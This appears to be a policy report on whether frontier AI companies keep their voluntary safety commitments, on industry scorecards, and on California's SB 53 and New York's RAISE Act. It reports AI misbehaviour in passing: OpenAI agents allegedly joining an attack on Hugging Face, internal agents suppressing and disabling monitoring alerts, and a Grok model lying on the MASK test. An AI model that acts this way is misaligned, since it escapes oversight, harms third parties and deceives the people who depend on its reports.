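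Three studies have scored companies across the industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether there is public proof that companies carried out their 2023 commitments, so it mainly answers the question about publication. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covers the question about specificity by assessing how much the companies' frameworks commit them to. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) combines evidence on all three questions into one grade per company. Most of what is known about companies' conduct comes from individual disputes in which outsiders noticed a company apparently departing from its own rules.

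### Public proof of the White House commitments

Fifteen companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text's wording. The commitment to red-team models, for example, became three indicators: whether the company's own staff tested its models, whether outsiders did, and whether the tests covered every kind of risk the text lists, including weapons, hacking and harms to society. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

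The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024. On average, the companies met 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four). The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, while the other ten averaged about 40%.

Companies did worse on testing than on the commitments as a whole. They averaged 35% on the three red-teaming indicators, and Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce scored zero on all three. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk area they had promised to cover.

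These scores measure public evidence that companies kept their commitments, so they can miss work that companies did not disclose. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no document showing that it had done what the indicator required, even if it had done the work without publishing evidence of it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and still scored zero for internal red-teaming, because it published nothing to show that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and scored badly on all of them.

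A company's silence is hardest to interpret when the commitment is to protect model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave any evidence of keeping this commitment. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% for it in their abstract, but the body of one version gives 22.9%. The higher figure includes Palantir, which the company-by-company results give full marks by default on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models. Leaving Palantir out gives about 18%, so 17% is the better figure to quote. Even so, it is weak evidence of how well companies guard their models, because publishing details of their defenses could help thieves.

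Other scores are probably too high. Companies whose models produce no audio or images received all four points for marking such content as AI-made. Scale AI earned 11 of 30 possible points, including these four, and excluding those four indicators would lower its score from 37% to 27%. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to the same government consortium, although the researchers found no sign that it shared information about risks.

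The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company satisfied the indicator for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies that sell models want to advertise those capabilities anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report publicly within about six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that readers can judge whether it changed the companies' behavior.

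The study describes the companies as they were in 2024, and some of the gaps it found have since narrowed. It assessed OpenAI on o1 and Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models the companies replaced long ago. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since signed agreements of their own. Leading developers also now describe their tests in much more detail, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. It is less clear than it was whether the promises still apply, because the companies said in 2023 that they intended to follow them until regulation covering the same issues came into force, and some laws now cover some of those issues.

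### Missing and late safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check because they required each company to publish a safety framework by early 2025. METR counted twelve company frameworks in December 2025. Two belonged to Magic and Nvidia, which had not signed in Seoul, so at most ten of the sixteen signatories had published one by then.

In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or from Z.ai, the Chinese company that had signed as Zhipu.ai. In February 2025, xAI issued a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders, and it published a more complete version in August, six months past its deadline, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

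These are the clearest broken promises on record, because anyone can see that the promised documents do not exist. Ignoring the Seoul commitments also had little consequence for Mistral and Z.ai, which remained signatories.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

A published framework may still promise very little. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyzes and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

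Vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning how likely and how severe a harm it is prepared to accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. On major decisions such as pausing development, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which let a company keep its commitment whether or not it acts. They also often leave unclear who makes the final decision.

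How bad a score of 18% is depends on the standard of comparison. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades of accidents and near-misses to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI. They also scored only whether a commitment was written down, not whether it was a good one or whether the company carried it out, so a company with careful staff but few written commitments would score badly.

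The comparison among the companies themselves is harder to explain away. Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined them. An imaginary company that adopted all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing anything. The results by area were:

| Area | Best existing practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
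| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 39% | 17% |

In risk analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39%, which fits the companies' argument that the science of measuring danger is immature. But governance measures such as naming an executive responsible for risk, or having internal auditors check whether staff follow the rules, require no scientific breakthrough, and other industries have long used both. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was also zero. The White House accord of September 2026 deals mainly with governance, so its six signatories could raise their governance scores considerably by doing what they signed, though the accord would do much less for the thresholds.

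### A specific rule, and what happened to it

One company, xAI, did set a numerical limit. In its August 2025 framework, it committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies.

One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to this model because it was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act as agents, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just below the limit.

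This looks like a breach on Gallagher's account, and xAI's defense would be stronger if the company had written the exception into the rule beforehand. The later score alone doesn't show whether xAI made the model more honest because of the limit, which is the purpose of a threshold, or worked on the test result until the model passed.

Outsiders could spot the problem only because xAI had published both a numerical standard for honesty and its model's result. If its framework had promised only "acceptable" honesty, the same release would not have broken that promise. This gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Ambiguity has helped at least one other developer. When critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required, OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

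A company can also change a promise before the time comes to keep it. In its original safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and the required safeguards were not ready. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the decision depend on what competitors do.

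None of these revisions necessarily broke the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds. But they weaken the Seoul promise to withhold a model, because a company can avoid ever having to do so by rewriting its conditions. Some revisions may be improvements, since a rule written in 2023 for models that did not yet exist can turn out to target the wrong things. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell improvements from weakened commitments unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

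### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's Summer 2026 index, the fourth edition, is the most recent assessment of the industry and covers nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute's staff collected public documents, press reports and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert graded only the areas that fit their expertise and decided for themselves which indicators mattered most.

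Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The table gives each company's overall grade, its grade for safety frameworks and its position on the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Signed, framework published |
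| Meta | D+ | C- | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Signed, no framework published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | D | Signed, framework published |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | F | Signed, no framework published |

The institute's text also gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for that grade.

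On testing, the reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each, well ahead of the other companies. They credited all three with structured efforts to draw out what their models can do, including tests of versions without the usual refusals. But no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, to measure how much more harm someone could do with that help. It is among the more direct ways to test a claim that a model would give an attacker little help.

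An overall grade also reflects military contracts, users' privacy, lobbying and lawsuits over harm to users, so a company could keep every safety commitment and still lose marks. As in the White House study, some of the grade depends on disclosure, and the institute acknowledges that it is difficult to distinguish a company that shares little from one that does little. This problem is greatest for the Chinese companies, which operate where government rules and draft standards carry more weight than voluntary pledges. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules to reduce the resulting bias.

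The institute also campaigns for AI regulation. Its index records whether each company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and concludes that safety "can no longer rest on self-governance". Seven outside experts gave the grades, but the institute chose the experts and the indicators. It also keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. These are reasons to be cautious about the difference between a C and a D+, but they matter much less for facts that anyone can check, such as the missing frameworks.

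The index and SaferAI's scores both put Anthropic first, but they are not independent studies. For safety frameworks, the institute's reviewers did their own grading but used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. The index is newer, and several companies had rewritten their frameworks since SaferAI scored them. The reviewers considered the new versions fuller, though still short of measurable thresholds and clear authority to stop a release. The index predates the attack on Hugging Face, the release of GPT-6 Astra and the White House accord.

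### A dispute over Google's Gemini 3

Google has faced more than one dispute about when it published safety documentation. One, in 2025, concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. That September, Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported worries in civil society that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments on testing and transparency by releasing models in a new way. A later dispute, over Gemini 3, is easier to follow because Gallagher reports Google's reply at each stage.

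Google's own Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety evaluations, which had shown the model was safe to release.

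A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing the model and its tests. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think already ran on the new model. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google pointed to evaluations of the previous one.

Whether Google broke its rule depends first on what counts as a "material" increase, which the framework does not define with a number. A score that more than doubles seems to qualify, though success at abstract puzzles is only indirect evidence that a model has become more dangerous.

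It also depends on which model Deep Think ran on. Gallagher's inference rests on the order of the two releases and the jump in performance, which are suggestive but not proof. If Google's first answer was right and Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, the old evaluations covered the right model but might still understate what it could do, because a model often achieves more when it can work on a problem for longer, as GPT-5.5 did in AISI's tests. The old results would apply only if Google had let Gemini 3 Pro reason as much in testing as it can in Deep Think, and the replies that Gallagher quotes do not show whether it did. If Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first answer was wrong and the old evaluations were of a different model.

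Google's second answer could clear it in either case. Its framework promises evaluation, and Google said that it had evaluated the model, though it had not shown anyone the results when the Midas Project asked. The public record therefore establishes that Google released a much stronger system before publishing new safety results for it, but not that Google failed to test it. Someone with access to the test logs and the model's internal name could probably settle this in an afternoon, but no outside body had the authority to ask for them.

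### What outsiders cannot observe

Every study of the companies' conduct is limited by what the companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what individual companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. For instance, it rated Anthropic's framework "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own answer to the questionnaire. It did not try to grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

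Outsiders also see little of what happens before a release. Companies use new models internally, sometimes widely, while testing continues. OpenAI was the only company in the index to disclose when its outside testing took place relative to this internal use, saying the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". For the other eight, outsiders do not know how long staff worked with a model before an independent tester saw it. A promise to test before release does not cover that period, even though an agent could break into other computers while running inside the company.

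It is equally hard for outsiders to see how a company judges whether a model is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since a finding of danger could have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But an outsider who reads only the conclusion cannot tell a sound decision from one swayed by commercial pressure, especially where the threshold is a matter of opinion.

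Employees are one of the few other sources of information about conduct. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and the institute's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that barred a former insider from disparaging the company. Without documents or witnesses, good conduct can also go unseen. Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview were public, but a company that dropped a dangerous model during training without announcing it would also have kept its Seoul promise, and it would get no credit in any of the three scorings.

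## Mandatory disclosure laws

A mandatory disclosure law requires a company to publish or report information, but not to reach a particular safety result. Food labelling laws, for example, require a manufacturer to print the sugar content on the packet but do not limit how much sugar it uses. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a disclosure law applies whether or not the company agrees to it, and the company can be fined for a missing or false disclosure. A binding testing standard would go further by setting the tests and the acceptable results, which a disclosure law leaves to the developer.

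California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

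SB 53 was California's second attempt. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and commissioned a group of experts to advise on next steps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Rules written too early could entrench bad policy, while waiting could leave the public exposed. A law that generates evidence about the risks can therefore inform better rules later.

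### What the two statutes require

Both laws cover the same companies. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties and the main fines apply only to large developers.

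The laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

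The table compares the statutes using AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing it, or having reason to believe it happened |
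| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Not required, but the developer must disclose how much it used | Same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First public summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

The central document is the safety framework, which must cover how the company sets its thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, how it responds to incidents and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" these topics, while New York requires one "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them, which may give New York officials more room to reject a vague document. A company that makes a material change to its framework must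 publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule partly addresses Stelling and colleagues' complaint about unexplained revisions, though neither statute sets a standard for judging the justification.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

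Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This gives officials information about the period before release, on which companies disclose very little. In California, a company can choose a different reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York the state must agree to it.

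Neither law requires an outside evaluation. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, and the transparency report must state how far they were involved. A developer that used none could comply by reporting that. Earlier drafts of both laws did require outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an August 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would also have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, which would have brought the law closer to a safety standard, but that provision was also dropped.

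The New York legislature first set much higher fines, of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the reduction. Gallagher argues that California's maximum fine of $1 million does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which was worth $730 billion when she wrote. That fine is less than two millionths of the company's value. But fines for several violations could add up, and an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules might cost it more in lost business than the fine would.

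Unlike New York's RAISE Act, California's law protects whistleblowers. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write further reporting rules. The office could in time require every company to report in the same format, which would make their disclosures easier to compare.

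### Which incidents count

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers the theft or alteration of model weights, or a loss of control, if this causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit the behavior and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

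The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much these requirements may leave out. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days. But a break-in at one company is unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage, and there were no reports of injuries. The attack could still qualify if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the escape showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and could plausibly have concluded that it had nothing to report.

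In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description.

A later episode fits the existing definition better because it happened in ordinary use and involved the developer's own controls. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed an incident report about this, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's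 public-records law.

### Where the nine frameworks agree and differ

The two statutes are similar because New York rewrote its law to match California's, but other frameworks also have much in common. CSIS compared nine: six state bills (including the vetoed SB 1047), the European Union's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal for legislation. All nine ask developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the risks of their models and take measures to reduce them. All except Anthropic's proposal also require security measures.

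The disclosure laws differ most on whether they require outside evaluation. California's SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Massachusetts bill leave it optional, while Illinois made it compulsory and a pending Michigan bill would do the same. Michigan's bill would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents, while the Massachusetts bill copies California's 15-day reporting deadline. The European code covers more models and a wider set of harms than any of the American laws.

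Even laws that use the same computing threshold may be unclear in scope. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Anthropic had no model on that list, yet it published a framework to comply with SB 53. Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to estimate it, and usually only the developer knows whether the law covers its model. California has asked its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, taking into account whether outsiders can verify them.

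The agreement on the four basic measures is weak evidence that they work. Many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups helped shape the frameworks, and state legislators tended to drop the provisions that companies opposed most. For example, SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely does not appear in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator. The measures shared by the nine frameworks therefore mostly reflect what companies would accept, much of which leading developers were already doing.

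### When a company's own rules become law

SB 53 mainly works by requiring companies to publish and follow safety frameworks they write themselves. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a legal case for deceiving consumers. Now California can fine it for the breach itself.

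This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the legal document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without committing the company to any safeguards at each level. Anthropic could then break a detailed promise in the voluntary policy without breaching the legal framework. A company might have a good reason to keep two documents, such as trying out ambitious rules without risking a fine whenever one proves impractical, but the state would still be enforcing the weaker one.

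The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its own rules arose about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cyber danger under its Preparedness Framework. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards" although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

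The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the framework's safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI did take precautions against people misusing the model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, it trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors diverted high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

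OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company considers the misalignment safeguards necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

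Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him, and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that even on OpenAI's reading, the company could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on stand-in tests, and an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

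If the critics are right about the framework's wording, OpenAI broke the framework by leaving out the safeguards, regardless of the model's autonomy. If OpenAI is right, the case depends on whether its stand-in tests were good enough, and SB 53 sets no standard for judging them. Outsiders would have had less to dispute if OpenAI had changed the framework before the release, because the company would not have appeared to be fitting the rule to the model.

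The text of SB 53 weakens OpenAI's ambiguity defense. The law's ban on misleading statements exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but its separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. A court could therefore find that OpenAI honestly misread its own framework and still fine the company for not doing what the framework required.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No official has publicly settled which reading is correct. After the Hugging Face attack, experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) questioned whether OpenAI had properly applied the same safeguards to models in large-scale internal use.

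OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, provides for rating each new model's risk from one to three in four categories: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September, the Midas Project further alleged that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra give no such ratings, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report based on a Fortune story. This is easier to check than what the group had alleged before. OpenAI denies breaking the law and says that the Preparedness Framework, under which it evaluated these models, remains the basis of its approach.

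The Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control, so evaluating a model under it may not cover everything in the newer document. SB 53 requires a company to summarize the assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned the levels but left them out, its transparency reports may be incomplete, and if it never assigned them, it may not have followed the framework. Anyone can check a system card for four numbers, but settling the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex requires judging an ability that nobody can measure well.

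### Why disclosure might change behavior

A disclosure law could make companies safer even if the state never fined anyone. The classic argument comes from Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), which showed that buyers who treat silence as bad news can push sellers into revealing what they know.

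Suppose many companies sell models with safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each company knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If all stay silent, buyers assume that each model has the average score of 50. Companies with higher scores then gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent companies score between 0 and 50 and assume an average of 25, so every company above 25 publishes too. This continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unraveling.

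Voluntary disclosure stops before it reaches the worst performers if publishing hurts a company. Suppose a company that publishes loses the equivalent of 10 points because it reveals something useful to rivals, and all companies below some score *x* stay silent. Buyers assume that a silent company scores *x*/2. A company at the cutoff does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *x* − 10 = *x*/2, which gives *x* = 20. The bottom fifth of companies never publish. In general the cutoff is twice the loss, so even a modest loss can protect the worst performers, the companies the public most needs to know about.

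The argument also assumes that companies know their own scores and that buyers know they do. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unraveling can fail when buyers think a silent company may have no information. This could happen in AI, where OpenAI had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and no company in the Future of Life Institute's index had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. A developer can also avoid bad news by not running a test. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk but does not specify which tests they must run.

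Disclosure laws also depend on companies being unable, or at least afraid, to lie. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements but gives the state no routine way to discover them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Officials can examine the confidential summaries, but companies write those too.

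Buyers need a common scale too. In the example, everyone knows that 60 is better than 50. With AI models, one company may publish its success rate over ten attempts and another over fifty, each against its own threshold. A reader cannot rank these results. Nor can a reader easily tell when a company has withheld an embarrassing result, because there is no agreed list of results to expect. A disclosure law without common tests is weakest here, because it can force every company to publish results without making them comparable.

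Finally, buyers must care about what the score measures. People choose a coding model mainly for how well it writes code, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. Customers may still care about a supplier's reputation, and large business customers have reason to avoid a model that could break into their systems. But customers probably care less about safety than the public does.

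If all these conditions held, a disclosure law would hardly be necessary, because companies would already have revealed everything. But Mistral and Z.ai had still published no safety framework more than a year after their Seoul deadline, so market pressure has evidently not been enough to make them publish. A legal duty can make companies publish something, but the information may still be hard to use.

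Supporters of SB 53 also intend disclosure to inform policymakers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure can give them the information they need to refine the law, since the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behavior. This benefit does not depend on customers, but it does require officials to receive details they could not find in a system card and to have the expertise to interpret them. Comparable results would help officials almost as much as they would help buyers.

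### The restaurant grades

The best-known study of disclosure and safety examines restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County, where results were comparable because county inspectors scored every restaurant out of 100 on the same inspection. In 1998, the county introduced grades for restaurants to show in their windows, with an A for a score of 90 or more. The county already inspected restaurants, but customers could now see the result before they sat down.

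In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose after the change and that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene. Inspectors might have become more generous once a grade could hurt a business, so they also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which inspectors do not control. Those admissions fell by about 20%. Scores also rose in cities where restaurants could choose whether to display the card, which fits the unraveling argument, since customers can take a missing card as a sign of a bad grade.

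The health result has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterward. Other southern counties that did not change their grading showed the same decline. The original study is still evidence that customers and restaurants respond to a simple public grade, but not that the grades made people healthier.

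SB 53 is very different from the Los Angeles system, in which restaurants could not choose what the inspection covered or carry it out themselves, and the person reading the card was the one who might get sick. A restaurant law modeled on SB 53 would let each owner write a hygiene code, inspect their own kitchen and post a summary in the window. It would prohibit owners from lying or ignoring their own code. Diners would learn something from the summaries but would struggle to use them to choose between restaurants. Even uniform inspections may not have reduced illness, so there is less reason to assume that publishing a company's own assessment will reduce harm from AI.

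### What the laws have produced so far

California's law, SB 53, has been in force for eleven months, and New York's has not yet taken effect. The most visible change is in what developers publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a framework to meet the legal requirements, and developers must now release a transparency report with each new frontier model. It is unclear how much of this SB 53 caused, because many developers already had safety frameworks before it took effect, and the leading ones were already publishing system cards.

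Because companies now have a legal duty to follow their frameworks, the Midas Project can point to a statute and an official with the power to act when it accuses OpenAI of departing from its own. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged GPT-5.3-Codex violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a plan of its choice, which it may change as needed, and to tell the truth about it.

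Nobody outside government yet knows how many incidents companies have reported. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual summary of the combined, anonymized reports. It should show whether companies are reporting any incidents, but it may not reveal which company had an incident or whether the company reported on time. The attorney general must begin a similar annual report on whistleblowers at the same time. *Trust but Verify* lists basic questions the state still has to settle, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

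The state's largest legal action against a frontier developer so far relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to change how OpenAI works.

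The choice of unfair competition and public nuisance law over SB 53 makes sense. SB 53 has higher fines, but it does not provide for court orders requiring developers to test more safely, and its definition of an incident may not cover the attack. The other two laws also let the state challenge unsafe conduct without first identifying a promise that OpenAI broke.

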